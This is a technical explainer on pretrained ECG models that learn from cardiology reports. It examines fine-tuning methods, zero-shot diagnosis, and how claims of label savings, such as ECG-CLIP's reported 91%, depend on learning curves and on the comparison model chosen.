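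Pham and colleagues tried a different solution with D-BETA, which had to judge whether an ECG and a report belonged together. For the mismatched examples, they chose from the 64 reports whose meaning was furthest from the correct one. This practically rules out labeling a report as a mismatch when it actually fits the ECG. D-BETA's accuracy on this task rose from about 75% to over 96%, but much of that increase is to be expected, since very different reports are easier to reject. A fairer test is how well the signal encoder worked afterwards, and its average AUC with 1% of the labeled data rose from 0.783 to 0.805. However, such mismatches give the model little practice at telling similar diagnoses apart, so it has to learn that from the rest of its training.

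*Contrastive Learning for Multi Label ECG Classification* (2026) addresses cases where two patients share some findings but not others. For example, one patient may have atrial fibrillation and a thickened left ventricle, and another may have atrial fibrillation and a conduction block. The method measures this overlap with the Jaccard score, the number of shared findings divided by the number of distinct findings across both patients, which is 1/3 for this pair. A loss that took the overlap into account gave better results than the standard version on most of the measures in the study. However, this approach requires a list of findings for each ECG, which free-text reports don't directly provide.

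A language model can make such a list. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-enhanced Multimodal ECG Representation Learning with Arbitrary-Lead Inputs*, used Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, to extract the heart findings from the MIMIC-IV-ECG reports. It found 341 names for findings. Merging synonyms left 252, and adding 25 broader categories, such as "myocardial infarction" for heart attacks in any location, made 277. Their model, K-MERL, learned both to match ECGs with reports and to predict which of the 277 were present in each ECG. Two reports that describe the same findings in different words therefore have the same prediction targets, although the matching task still treats them as different.

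Lewis and colleagues may have reduced the problem without aiming to. Each time MS-ECG-FM processes an ECG, the program randomly picks one of the hospital texts linked to it. They did this to help the model learn a wider range of features, but it should also make identical texts less frequent, because two patients with the same ECG report are unlikely to have the same discharge summary.

### Keeping the details that reports leave out

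Matching ECGs with reports helps a model retain the information that cardiologists write down, but does less to preserve other information in the signal. *Information-theoretic Multimodal Representation Learning for Electrocardiogram Signals* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of report-based training, because reports mostly contain high-level descriptions and may leave out fine details of the waves. Such details could matter for diseases that cardiologists don't usually recognize on an ECG, such as amyloidosis. Its proposed method, MERIT, combines report matching with masked reconstruction so that the model retains more of the signal.

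Pham and colleagues had the opposite concern. They argue that a model trained mainly to reconstruct signals becomes good at filling gaps but less good at telling diagnoses apart, so they strengthened the matching part of D-BETA's training.

The D-BETA team's results suggest that reconstruction is useful overall. They trained a version of the model without masked reconstruction of ECGs or text, then tested it on four sets of diagnoses without giving it any labeled examples. On the broad diagnostic categories of PTB-XL, a public German database, its AUC was 0.703, compared with 0.762 for the full model. On two other datasets, its AUC was about 0.02 lower than the full model's. But on PTB-XL's labels for wave shape, it did slightly better, with 0.674 against 0.661. This is surprising, because reconstruction should help most with wave shape, but the difference is small enough that it could be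 chance. The team removed both kinds of reconstruction together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

D-BETA, TRACE and MERIT combine reconstruction and matching in a single training objective. ECG-CLIP was trained on reconstruction first, then on matching ECG signals with reports. With separate steps, the reconstruction loss no longer applies during matching, and the signal encoder can gradually lose what it learned earlier. But the first step needs no text, so a team can include recordings that have no report.

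CardioLoom also learned in sequence, starting from DeepECG-SSL, a signal-only model. To preserve what that model had learned, Yu and colleagues kept its convolutional layers frozen throughout training and froze the whole signal encoder for the first 500 adjustments. New projection heads usually start with random settings, so the encoder's earliest adjustments would otherwise have been based on meaningless similarities. The press release on ECG-CLIP doesn't mention whether the Scripps team did something similar.

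### How the method reached ECGs

The two-way loss comes from radiology. Zhang and colleagues, at Stanford University, wanted to train models on medical images without paying experts to label them. The usual approach was to start from a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. But chest X-rays look alike, and a model that can tell dogs from cars may not be good at finding a faint shadow on a lung. Their method, ConVIRT, matched each X-ray with a randomly chosen sentence from its report. On four classification tasks, it did as well as or better than a model that started from ImageNet, using only 10% as much labeled data.

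Radford and colleagues created CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) by simplifying ConVIRT and applying it to 400 million images with captions from the internet. They trained both encoders from scratch, used the whole text instead of a single sentence, and made the temperature a learned parameter, starting from 0.07. They had first tried to train a model to predict the exact words of each caption, but this was slow because people can describe the same picture in many ways. Switching from word prediction to matching images with captions made learning about four times as efficient in their comparison.

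Researchers then replaced the images with ECGs. *Zero-Shot ECG Classification with Multimodal Learning and Test-time Clinical Knowledge Enhancement* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced MERL, which matches ECGs with their reports and also matches two altered versions of the same ECG. CardioLoom later adopted the second kind of matching. MERL could classify ECGs without labeled examples, and its developers tested it on six public datasets, which gave later teams a benchmark for their own models.

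Public ECG databases often contain only short diagnostic statements, so *ECG Semantic Integrator (ESI)* (Yu, Guo and Sano, 2024) used a language model to expand them with information from two ECG textbooks. For a right bundle branch block, for example, the expanded text mentions a prolonged QRS complex and an M-shaped pattern in leads V1 to V3. The text also includes the patient's age and sex, which makes identical descriptions less common. But it describes how a condition usually looks, and a particular patient's ECG may look different. ESI also added word prediction, which CLIP's developers had dropped, to matching. *IECG* (2026) combines the two as well, and adds diagnostic criteria to the reports.

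D-BETA added masked reconstruction of both the ECG and the text. It also replaced the competition between reports with a separate yes-or-no decision for each pair, which uses less memory. Identical reports are still a problem, because the program marks an identical report from another patient as a "no".

| Model | Training pairs | Text |
|---|---|---|
| ConVIRT | 217,000 (chest) and 48,000 (bone) | Radiology reports |
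| CLIP | 400 million | Captions from the internet |
| MERL | 771,693 | Machine ECG reports |
| ESI | About 660,000 | Descriptions written by a language model |
| D-BETA | 779,891 | Machine ECG reports |
| CardioLoom | 2,781,289 | Cardiologists' reports, translated |
| ECG-CLIP | 1,679,884 | Overread reports |

ConVIRT trained separate models for chest and bone images, which is why it has two figures.

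The two training steps, the use of overread reports and the size of the dataset are documented for ECG-CLIP. The model almost certainly also has a signal encoder, a text encoder and a shared embedding space, because it matches signals with text. It probably uses a two-way loss and unit-length embeddings, as CLIP and most of its successors do, and a temperature of around 0.07 is a reasonable guess for the same reason. How it treats identical reports is much harder to infer, because teams have handled them in very different ways and unmodified CLIP would not handle them at all.

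## Building a detector for one disease from few labeled ECGs

After pretraining, a model can turn an ECG into an embedding, but it has no output for any particular disease. Researchers can add one by training a small classifier on the embeddings of labeled ECGs, and they can also adjust some or all of the pretrained model. A model that has learned from text can also do zero-shot classification, which uses a written description of the disease instead of labeled ECGs.

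The Scripps press release doesn't name the team's method. It describes detectors that learned from labels, which rules out zero-shot classification. Some had only ten positive examples, so the most likely choice, at least for those, is a small classifier on unchanged embeddings.

### A linear classifier on frozen embeddings

The simplest method keeps the signal encoder frozen. Researchers run each labeled ECG through it once, store the embedding and train a linear classifier on the stored numbers. For an embedding of 768 numbers, a common size, the classifier calculates:

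z = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₇₆₈h₇₆₈

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h₁ to h₇₆₈ are the numbers in the embedding, w₁ to w₇₆₈ are their weights, and b is a constant that makes the classifier more or less likely to output "yes". The second line turns the total, z, into a probability p between 0 and 1. If an embedding had only two numbers, 2 and −1, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −3, z would be −0.5 and p would be 0.38.

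Training adjusts the weights and the constant, 769 values in total, so that p rises for positives and falls for negatives. A network trained from scratch has far more values to fit. The one in a comparison described below had 9.72 million, about 12,600 times as many.

A classifier with fewer adjustable values is generally less likely to fit chance patterns in the data, but 769 is still a lot for ten positive ECGs. A linear classifier with 769 values can almost always separate 110 ECGs perfectly, even with random labels, so a perfect score on the training examples is no evidence that it has learned to detect the disease. The arrangement of the embeddings matters more than the number of adjustable values.

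Suppose the embeddings of positives and negatives form two round clouds whose centers are three standard deviations apart. A classifier based on the exact centers would have an AUC of 0.98. In practice, the center of the positives has to be estimated by averaging the few labeled examples. With ten positives and plenty of negatives, the AUC would be only about 0.75, because small errors in all 768 numbers of the estimated center add up. With 100 positives, it would be 0.94.

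But if the embeddings varied in only 50 independent directions, ten positives would be enough for an AUC of about 0.96. Real embeddings don't divide this cleanly into independent directions, but their numbers are usually correlated, so they vary in fewer than 768. A good pretrained model helps by separating the disease from everything else and by removing variation unrelated to disease.

Liu and colleagues tested linear classifiers on K-MERL, their model trained on ECG reports, and compared them with a convolutional network trained from scratch. They used six sets of labels from three public databases. The table gives the average AUC over the six sets.

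| Share of training ECGs | Linear classifier on K-MERL | Network trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.696 | 0.551 |
| 10% | 0.828 | 0.674 |
| 100% | 0.892 | 0.772 |

At 1%, each set had only about 50 to 170 training ECGs, and the network trained from scratch did little better than guessing. K-MERL did better, but its results were still modest, with only 0.601 on PTB-XL's labels for wave shape. That set had about 72 training ECGs for 19 labels, so some labels may have had one positive example or none.

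A linear classifier fails if the embedding doesn't separate ECGs with the disease from those without it. The pretrained model may have discarded the relevant detail or kept it in a form that a weighted sum can't pick out. More labels don't fix either problem. Liu and colleagues also tested ST-MEM, a model that learned by masked reconstruction. On PTB-XL's five broad diagnostic categories, a linear classifier on its frozen embeddings had an AUC of 0.714 with all 17,084 training ECGs, while the network trained from scratch reached 0.816 with the same labels.

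### Adjusting the pretrained model

If a linear classifier isn't good enough, researchers can also use the labels to adjust the pretrained model, which is called fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning can change every value in the model. Partial fine-tuning changes only the last few layers, on the assumption that the earlier layers detect basic wave shapes that are much the same for every task.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper alternative. It freezes a large table of values, W, and adds a correction made by multiplying two narrow tables:

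W′ = W + BA

A table of 768 by 768 has 589,824 values. If B is 768 by 16 and A is 16 by 768, the program has to fit only 24,576 values, about 4% as many. The drawback is that it can make only corrections of this form.

*Domain-Adapted Fine-Tuning of ECG Foundation Models* (Do, Do and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on a public set of 100,000 ECGs from Columbia University Irving Medical Center in New York. The labels came from heart ultrasounds and covered six conditions: a weakly pumping left ventricle, a thickened left ventricle, a weak right ventricle and three kinds of valve disease. The team started with ECG-FM, a pretrained signal-only model with 12 Transformer layers, and continued pretraining it on the Columbia training recordings before using any labels.

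| What the team trained with labels | Values adjusted (millions) | AUC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier, ECG-FM frozen | 0.60 | 0.823 | 0.367 |
| Small classifier and LoRA | 1.19 | 0.820 | 0.352 |
| Classifier and last Transformer layer | 13.11 | 0.840 | 0.398 |
| Classifier and last 5 layers | 41.46 | 0.850 | 0.417 |
| Classifier and last 9 layers | 69.81 | 0.851 | 0.426 |
| Classifier and all 12 layers | 91.08 | 0.850 | 0.430 |
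| Entire model | 91.48 | 0.848 | 0.420 |
| New network from scratch | 9.72 | 0.825 | 0.383 |

The scores are averages over the six conditions. Adjusting the last five layers clearly improved on the frozen model, but adjusting more layers changed the AUC by at most 0.002. Adjusting the entire model, including the early convolutional layers, brought no benefit. The classifier on the frozen model was nonlinear, with two layers and about 600,000 values, but it still did no better than the network trained from scratch. Much of the information that Do and colleagues needed was evidently hard to extract from ECG-FM's embeddings.

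LoRA did slightly worse than the frozen model alone. This is odd because LoRA could have matched the frozen model by leaving its correction at zero. The team tested only one version, with tables 16 values wide. The training settings may have caused the drop, so the result is weak evidence against LoRA in general.

Pretraining did not always help. Do and colleagues also fine-tuned two other pretrained models, ECGFounder and HuBERT-ECG, which had AUCs of 0.823 and 0.818, slightly below that of the network trained from scratch. The extra pretraining on Columbia's recordings did help ECG-FM, raising its AUC from 0.839 to 0.850 when they adjusted the last five layers. A hospital could do the same with its own archive, since this step needs neither labels nor reports.

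One model trained on all six conditions also performed slightly better than six separate detectors, with an AUC of 0.850 compared with 0.846. Learning to detect one disease may help a model detect related ones. However, the team adjusted five layers in the shared model and three in each separate one, which could also explain the small difference.

All of these detectors had plenty of labels. About 34,000 of the training ECGs were positive for at least one condition, an average of at least 5,700 positives per condition. With only ten positives, the detectors could easily rank differently, because a model with 41 million adjustable values has many ways to memorize ten recordings.

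The choice of method therefore depends mainly on the number of labels. A linear classifier is the safest choice with a few dozen positive examples, and researchers can reuse the same stored embeddings for every new disease. Partial fine-tuning becomes a good option with thousands of positives. Full fine-tuning makes most sense when the new recordings differ greatly from the pretraining recordings, for example because they come from another kind of device.

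With enough labels, a pretrained model may not be worth the extra computation. *Foundation models for generalizable electrocardiogram interpretation* compares DeepECG-SSL, the signal-only model that CardioLoom started from, with DeepECG-SL, which learned from labels. DeepECG-SSL did better on tasks with limited training data. DeepECG-SL did as well on traditional ECG diagnoses and was 60 times smaller and 29 times faster.

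### Whether a dozen ECGs are enough

The press release supports Quer's figure of roughly a dozen confirmed ECGs per disease with a comparison between models. HMP Global Learning Network reports that ECG-CLIP did better than the three signal-only models with as few as ten positive examples, but gives no AUC for that test. If the other models had scored 0.60 and ECG-CLIP 0.70, ECG-CLIP would have been clearly better but still of little use to a doctor. It may well have scored much higher, but we can't tell from the ranking alone.

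A hospital would need far more ECGs from patients with the disease to test a detector than to train it, because testing has to measure how many patients the detector misses and how many false alarms it raises. Suppose a hospital trains a detector on a dozen confirmed cases and tests it on ten others, each from a different patient. If the detector catches eight of the ten, the true share of cases it catches could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

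Quer's figure of a dozen also doesn't include negatives. In the earlier example with 50 independent directions, ten positives and ten negatives would give an AUC of about 0.93. Using a hundred negatives would raise it to 0.95, and an unlimited number would raise it to 0.96. So a few hundred negatives may be enough to rank patients reasonably well.

Setting the threshold for an alarm takes many more labeled ECGs. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of healthy patients, a sample of 100 healthy patients has a 37% chance of containing no false alarms, which would make the detector look perfect. A sample of 10,000 would contain about 100 false alarms, enough to estimate the rate fairly precisely.

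Negative examples are usually easy to find for a rare disease, since almost any ECG in the archive will do. The Scripps team tested its disease detectors on a dataset of more than 800,000 ECGs, nearly all of which must have been negative for a disease as rare as amyloidosis. A few supposed negatives will come from patients with undiagnosed disease, but they should do little harm if the disease is rare.

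Do and colleagues tested the effect of having fewer negative examples. They kept every training ECG with at least one of the six conditions and removed some of the roughly 38,000 that had none. Removing half of these made little difference, but removing 90% lowered the AUC from 0.850 to 0.824 and the AUPRC from 0.417 to 0.383, so the detector lost nearly all the gain from fine-tuning.

That experiment also changed the mix of negatives. Most of those left after the removal had some other heart condition, because a patient with valve disease, for example, still counted as a negative for a thickened ventricle. The model was trained on fewer people with none of the six conditions, although they made up a large part of the test set. A detector for amyloidosis would need negatives that include both ordinary patients and patients whose heart muscle is thick for another reason, such as high blood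 pressure.

### Ten ECGs from three patients

Quer's statement refers to the number of ECGs, and a dozen ECGs can come from far fewer patients because people with serious heart disease tend to have several recordings.

Repeat recordings add less information than new patients do. Statisticians estimate how many independent examples a set of related ones is worth with this formula:

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

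Here n is the number of ECGs, m is the average number per patient, and ρ (rho) measures how similar ECGs from the same patient are, from 0 (no more similar than ECGs from different patients) to 1 (identical). Ten ECGs from three patients give an m of 3.3. They are equivalent to about 3.5 independent examples if ρ is 0.8, and about 4.6 if ρ is 0.5.

Three patients are also unlikely to show the full range of a disease. Suppose one of them has a right bundle branch block, unrelated to the amyloidosis, and contributed six of the ten recordings. The classifier would probably treat the block as a sign of amyloidosis. It would then raise false alarms for people who have only the block, and could miss amyloidosis patients who don't have it. It would be fairer to report how many patients the detector needs, using one ECG from each.

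Repeat ECGs from the same patient also affect testing. In the Columbia data, the training set can contain several ECGs from one patient, but the validation and test sets include only each patient's latest. To see how much the difference between two models could vary by chance, Lewis and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of patients instead of recordings and recalculated the difference each time. Drawing recordings would have treated a patient's repeat ECGs as independent evidence and made small differences look more certain than they were.

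### Zero-shot classification

A model trained to match ECGs with reports can also match them with other text. In zero-shot classification, researchers pass a phrase such as "atrial fibrillation" through the text encoder and use the similarity between its embedding and the ECG's embedding as the score for the disease. They need labeled ECGs only for testing and for choosing a threshold, not for training.

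The other ECG-CLIP, by Xue Zhou and colleagues, assesses its 18 conditions this way, without labels for any of them. The University of Aizu reports AUCs above 0.90 for rhythm abnormalities. The model also did well on children's ECGs, although it was trained only on adults'.

Zhou and colleagues compared their zero-shot model with two supervised models. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a software vendor's summary of the paper, the three models' average AUCs on the internal test were within about 0.03, but the supervised models' AUPRCs were higher by 0.199 and 0.183 on average. A gap like that usually means the zero-shot model raised many more false alarms for uncommon conditions, since AUC can stay high despite them. On data from elsewhere, the zero-shot model's AUC was higher than the supervised models' by 0.020 and 0.012.

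In K-MERL's tests, classifying ECGs from a description alone (zero-shot) worked better than a linear classifier trained on 1% of the training ECGs, but worse than one trained on 10%. The average AUCs over the six public label sets were 0.765 for zero-shot, 0.696 for 1% and 0.828 for 10%. *SuPreME* (2025), another model trained on findings that a language model extracted from reports, had a similar zero-shot average of 0.772 over 106 conditions.

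These averages depend on which conditions the tests include. Liu and colleagues checked which of the 277 findings in K-MERL's training also appeared among the test categories. They counted two names as a match if their text-encoder similarity was above 0.95, and found 35 matches. K-MERL did worse on the remaining test categories, which it had not learned as named findings.

MERL, an earlier model that learned from whole reports without a list of findings, also did worse on those categories. They may therefore be harder to recognize or rarer in the reports, apart from any advantage K-MERL got from its list. Either explanation suggests that zero-shot detection will work less well for rare diseases.

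*Interpretable Multimodal Zero-Shot ECG Diagnosis via Structured Clinical Knowledge Alignment* (Tang, Pham and colleagues, 2025) replaced the name of the disease with a list of its signs. Its method, ZETA, uses D-BETA's frozen encoders. Three language models proposed signs for and against each condition, and a doctor specializing in cardiology corrected them. For first-degree heart block, a delay between the upper and lower chambers, one sign in favor is a gap of more than 200 milliseconds between the start of the P wave and the QRS complex, and a shorter gap is a sign against. ZETA measures how similar the ECG is to each statement, scales the results to between 0 and 1, and subtracts the average for the signs against from the average for the signs in favor.

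On the same six public label sets, the version with the doctor's corrections averaged an AUC of 0.783, compared with 0.772 for D-BETA using its own descriptions. (Tang and colleagues give ZETA's average as 0.772, but their six individual results average 0.783.) The uncorrected signs did slightly better, at 0.792. The doctor's wording was more medically accurate, but the encoder had learned from machine reports and may have responded better to text that resembled them. The approach also depends heavily on the underlying model. With MERL's encoders, the same kind of lists lowered the average from 0.753 to 0.639.

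A second test covered six common abnormalities that doctors can see on the trace. ZETA's average AUC was 0.905, while D-BETA alone reached 0.968, about the same as a fully supervised network at 0.966. For atrial fibrillation, ZETA scored 0.775 and D-BETA 0.982. The supervised network's AUCs appear to be calculated from yes-or-no answers, which usually give a lower AUC than a full ranking, so D-BETA may not have matched it.

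ZETA's advantage is that a doctor can see which signs contributed to a score. Tang and colleagues gave two physicians 48 ECGs along with ZETA's lists of signs. The physicians were right 86.5% of the time and ZETA alone 71.6%, but the physicians wrongly reported an abnormality more often than ZETA did. The study didn't test the physicians without ZETA, so it can't show whether the lists helped.

Describing amyloidosis to the model by name or by a list of signs is unlikely to work well. ECG reports seldom mention the disease, so the model has had little chance to learn which pattern goes with the name. A list could include low voltage, but many patients don't have it, and other conditions cause it too. A classifier trained on even a few confirmed cases could work better, because it can use patterns in the embedding that nobody has described.

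## Measuring how many labels are saved

The claim that ECG-CLIP needs about 91% less labeled data comes from comparing learning curves. A learning curve plots a detector's accuracy against its label budget, the number of labeled examples it is trained on. To draw one, researchers train the same detector with, perhaps, 10 positive examples, then 30, then 100, and score each version on test ECGs. The curve usually rises steeply at first and then flattens, because the hundredth example of a disease adds less new information than the tenth.

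### Reading the saving off two curves

Suppose researchers compare an older model with a newer one. The AUCs in this table are made up.

| Positive ECGs | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 300 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

The researchers choose a budget N for the older model and note its AUC. Then they look for N*, the budget at which the newer model reaches the same AUC. The saving is:

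saving = 1 − N*/N

With 1,000 positives, the older model has an AUC of 0.86. The newer model has an AUC of 0.85 with 100 positives and 0.88 with 300, so it reaches 0.86 somewhere in between. The researchers didn't train it on any budget in that range, so they have to estimate N*. The budgets in the table roughly triple at each step, so it makes sense to interpolate on a log scale. An AUC of 0.86 is a third of the way from 0.85 to 0.88, which puts N* at 100 × 3^(1/3), or about 144 positives. The saving is 1 − 144/1,000, or about 86%. Linear interpolation would put N* at 167 and the saving at 83%.

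The saving also depends on N. With 100 positives, the older model has an AUC of 0.78, which the newer one reaches with about 21, a saving of 79%. If the newer model's AUC levels off below the older model's, no number of labels will be enough to match it, and N* doesn't exist.

### The test of ECG-CLIP

The Scripps team trained its detectors on 10 to 1,000 positives and used five-fold cross-validation, which means dividing the data into five parts, training on four, testing on the fifth, and repeating until each part has been the test set once. Averaging the five results matters most when there are few positives, because the performance of a detector trained on ten depends heavily on which ten it gets. Five repeats still leave some uncertainty. If the five AUCs typically differed from their average by 0.05, the average could easily be off by 0.02.

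The team reports savings of 88.9% to 92.7% for detecting the three diseases and predicting atrial fibrillation, and 83.1% to 93.7% for the other outcomes, such as death within 30 days. The percentages look similar, but the numbers of labels differ quite a lot:

| Saving | Positives needed instead of 1,000 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 83.1% | 169 | 5.9-fold |
| 88.9% | 111 | 9.0-fold |
| 91% | 90 | 11-fold |
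| 92.7% | 73 | 14-fold |
| 93.7% | 63 | 16-fold |

For the same starting budget, the outcome with the smallest saving needs 2.7 times as many labels as the one with the largest.

According to HMP Global Learning Network, the 91% average compares ECG-CLIP with "the next-best model trained on the full dataset". The press release doesn't define "next-best model" or "full dataset". The next-best model could be one of the three signal-only models, the general foundation model or a supervised baseline, and it could differ between diseases. Needing 91% fewer labels than a good signal-only model would be much more impressive than needing 91% fewer than a network trained from scratch.

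"Full dataset" could mean the largest budget in the test, 1,000 positives. Then 91% less means that ECG-CLIP needed about 90 positives to match the next-best model. A dozen, the number Quer mentions, would be 98.8% fewer. The phrase could also mean every labeled ECG available for training. A common disease such as a heart attack might have 5,000 positives, and 91% fewer would be 450.

"Matched" is also ambiguous. It could mean that ECG-CLIP reached the same AUC or that the difference was no longer statistically significant. The second standard is easier to meet, particularly for a disease with few positive cases in the test set, and would make the saving in labels look larger.

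### How a small lead becomes a large saving

By definition, ECG-CLIP's AUC at N* equals the next-best model's AUC at N. So ECG-CLIP's lead when both models have N labels equals the rise in its own AUC from N* to N, which is 0.03 in the made-up example.

The differences between the models mostly disappeared at larger label budgets. If ECG-CLIP's lead over the next-best model also mostly disappeared at the full budget, ECG-CLIP gained very little from the last 91% of the labels. Its learning curve would then have been nearly flat over that range, so a tiny difference in AUC would correspond to a huge difference in the number of labels.

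Suppose the newer model's AUC rises by g each time the number of labels increases tenfold, and its lead at the full budget is d. To lose that lead, it has to give up labels by a factor of 10^(d/g), so:

saving = 1 − 10^(−d/g)

| Lead at the full budget (d) | Saving if g is 0.01 (flat curve) | Saving if g is 0.10 (steep curve) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 68% | 11% |
| 0.010 | 90% | 21% |
| 0.015 | 97% | 29% |

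On the flat curve, changing the lead by 0.005 can move the saving from 90% to 68% or 97%. Few tests are precise enough to rule out an error of that size. For a detector with a true AUC of 0.90, tested on 500 positives and many more negatives, the measured AUC has a standard error of about 0.009. Comparing two models on the same ECGs cancels some of that error, but usually not all of it.

The saving can still be real. If the model performs almost as well with 90 labels as with 1,000, a hospital should stop at 90. But the percentage doesn't show how much worse another model would be with the same 90 labels. To judge that, the hospital needs both models' AUCs at the number of labels it can obtain, and the press release gives none.

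Al-Masud, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff (2025), in *Benchmarking ECG FMs*, measured learning curves for three pretrained models, using labels from heart ultrasounds in the same public Columbia data that Do and colleagues used. The comparator was S4, a small but strong supervised baseline. They fitted each model's results with this formula:

1 − AUC = C × N^(−α) + L₀

N is the number of labeled ECGs, positive and negative together. C sets the height of the curve, α (alpha) sets how quickly the error falls as labels are added, and L₀ is the error that would remain with unlimited labels. The team then calculated N*/N, the share of S4's labels that each pretrained model would need for the same AUC. Subtracting that share from 1 gives the saving:

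| Labeled ECGs for S4 | ECGFounder | ECG-JEPA | ECG-CPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 70% | 89% | 79% |
| 500 | 60% | 83% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 49% | 73% | 66% |
| 2,000 | 38% | 60% | 60% |

Al-Masud and colleagues summarize this as a 3.3- to 9-fold improvement in label efficiency. Both ends of that range come from the first row. With 2,000 ECGs, the improvement is only 1.6- to 2.5-fold.

The fitted formulas also give the AUCs behind these savings. With 2,000 ECGs, S4's error is 0.677 × 2,000^(−0.206) + 0.089, or 0.230, so its AUC is 0.770, compared with 0.786 for ECG-JEPA. This lead of less than 0.02 corresponds to a saving of about 60%. With 10,000 ECGs, the lead shrinks to 0.003, but the saving is still about 19%. When Al-Masud and colleagues used all the training ECGs and a wider set of labels, S4 was slightly ahead, with an AUC of 0.819 compared with 0.817, so ECG-JEPA no longer saved any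 labels.

The largest savings are the least certain. The team repeatedly halved the training set, down to 1/128 of its full size. If they started with about 72,000 ECGs, as Do and colleagues did, the smallest subset had about 560. The figures for 250 and 500 ECGs would then come from extending the fitted curves below the smallest size the team tested. The ninefold improvement depends on how well ECG-JEPA would do with about 27 labeled ECGs, far fewer than in that subset.

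The models' ranking doesn't follow the size of their pretraining datasets. ECG-JEPA had the largest savings at small budgets after pretraining on about 174,000 ECGs, while ECGFounder and ECG-CPC each had 10.7 million. The models also differ in design and training method, so this isn't evidence that less data is better.

An earlier model, HeartBEiT, also shows the effect of flat curves. In *A foundational vision transformer improves diagnostic performance for electrocardiograms*, Vaid, Jiang and colleagues (2023) converted 8.5 million ECGs from New York hospitals into images and trained HeartBEiT to fill in hidden patches. They report that, with a tenth of the labeled data, it matched two convolutional networks and a transformer, none of which had been pretrained on ECGs.

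For detecting a weakly pumping heart, HeartBEiT and the two convolutional networks had the same AUC on the internal test with all 511,491 labeled ECGs. If HeartBEiT really had matched that AUC with a tenth of the ECGs, the rest did not raise its AUC. The convolutional networks may also have been close to their final AUCs with a tenth of the ECGs. A network that levels off early could appear to save 90% of the labels even when compared with itself, so a fair test should also report how many labels the comparator needed to get near its own final AUC.

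The comparison at 1% of the data is more informative, although 1% meant very different things for HeartBEiT's three tasks:

| Task | ECGs in the 1% subset | Approximate positives | HeartBEiT's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly pumping heart | 5,114 | 940 | 0.86 |
| Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy | 788 | 295 | 0.77 |
| Heart attack with a raised ST segment | 174 | 10 | 0.88 |

The "small" budget for detecting a weakly pumping heart was about as large as the Scripps team's largest. ResNet-152, one of the convolutional networks, reached 0.84 with the same ECGs, 0.02 below HeartBEiT. The budget for the heart attack task was closer to the Scripps team's smallest, and HeartBEiT did best there even though that task had the fewest positives. A raised ST segment is visible on the trace, so a model may need only a few examples to connect it with the label. The result is encouraging for small budgets in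 general, but it is weak evidence about amyloidosis, which has no equally clear sign.

Vaid and colleagues' labels for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy may also have limited that detector's performance. They came from a program that searched ultrasound reports for any mention of the disease, and about 37% of the training ECGs counted as positive, a very high share for an uncommon disease. The team may have selected patients to get more cases, but the search could also have picked up reports in which a doctor considered the disease and ruled it out.

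### How the comparator changes the saving

The result for CardioLoom, the Shanghai model, looks almost identical to ECG-CLIP's. Yu and colleagues trained CardioLoom on labels for 45 routine ECG diagnoses, using all the training patients, then 10% of them, then 1%. They did the same with a supervised control, a network that has the same design as CardioLoom's signal encoder but starts from random values. The scores are AUPRCs averaged over the 45 diagnoses.

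| Training patients | Labeled ECGs | CardioLoom | Supervised control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,637 (1%) | 5,218 | 0.420 | 0.206 |
| 16,370 (10%) | 50,043 | 0.559 | 0.366 |
| 163,700 (100%) | 505,171 | 0.624 | 0.549 |

With a tenth of the patients, CardioLoom did slightly better than the control with all of them. If we estimate between the first two rows, as in the made-up example, CardioLoom would reach 0.549 with about 8.5% of the patients, a saving of 91.5%. The result was similar on ECGs from other sources, where CardioLoom averaged 0.401 with 10% of the patients and the control averaged 0.394 with all of them.

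With a stronger comparator, the saving is much smaller. The signal-only model DeepECG-SSL scored 0.615 with all the labels. CardioLoom would need roughly 73% of the patients to match that score, a saving of about 27%. This estimate assumes a straight line between two measured points. Learning curves tend to rise above such a line, so the true saving is probably somewhat higher. Even so, the saving depends heavily on the comparator, so it matters which model was "next-best" in the Scripps test.

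The supervised control may also have been undertrained. Yu and colleagues trained it for 12,000 updates on batches of 128 ECGs, or about three passes through the full training set. Al-Masud and colleagues allowed 100 passes and used a basic learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, that was 20 times higher. Small adjustments and a few passes suit a pretrained model that already works fairly well, but a network with random starting values may still be improving when training ends. If longer training had raised the control's score from 0.549 to 0.58, CardioLoom's saving would have fallen from 91.5% to about 79%.

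Al-Masud and colleagues also trained two of their networks from scratch, which helps separate the effect of pretraining from that of the network's design. With N at 250 ECGs, the fitted curves give ECG-CPC a saving of 79% compared with S4 but only 60% compared with the same network without pretraining, so some of its advantage over S4 came from the design. ECGFounder's saving was larger against its own network trained from scratch (80%) than against S4 (70%), because that network did worse than S4.

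A pretrained model can look very good when it is compared with a very weak one. *Wearable-Echo-FM* (Oikonomou, Aminorroaya and Khera, 2026) describes a Yale model that reads single-lead ECGs, the kind a smartwatch records. It learned by matching 194,551 ECGs with reports from the patients' heart ultrasounds. The team then fine-tuned it with labels for three conditions and compared it with a convolutional network trained from scratch. In the smallest comparison they report, both models used about 0.5% of the labeled data, which was 617 to 1,251 ECGs depending on the condition (Brown, 2026, *AI may reveal hidden heart disease through a simple wrist-style ECG*).

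| Condition | Pretrained, 0.5% | From scratch, 0.5% | Pretrained, all | From scratch, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak pumping | 0.855 | 0.548 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| Poor relaxation and filling | 0.819 | 0.582 | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Any of several structural diseases | 0.863 | 0.496 | 0.887 | 0.869 |

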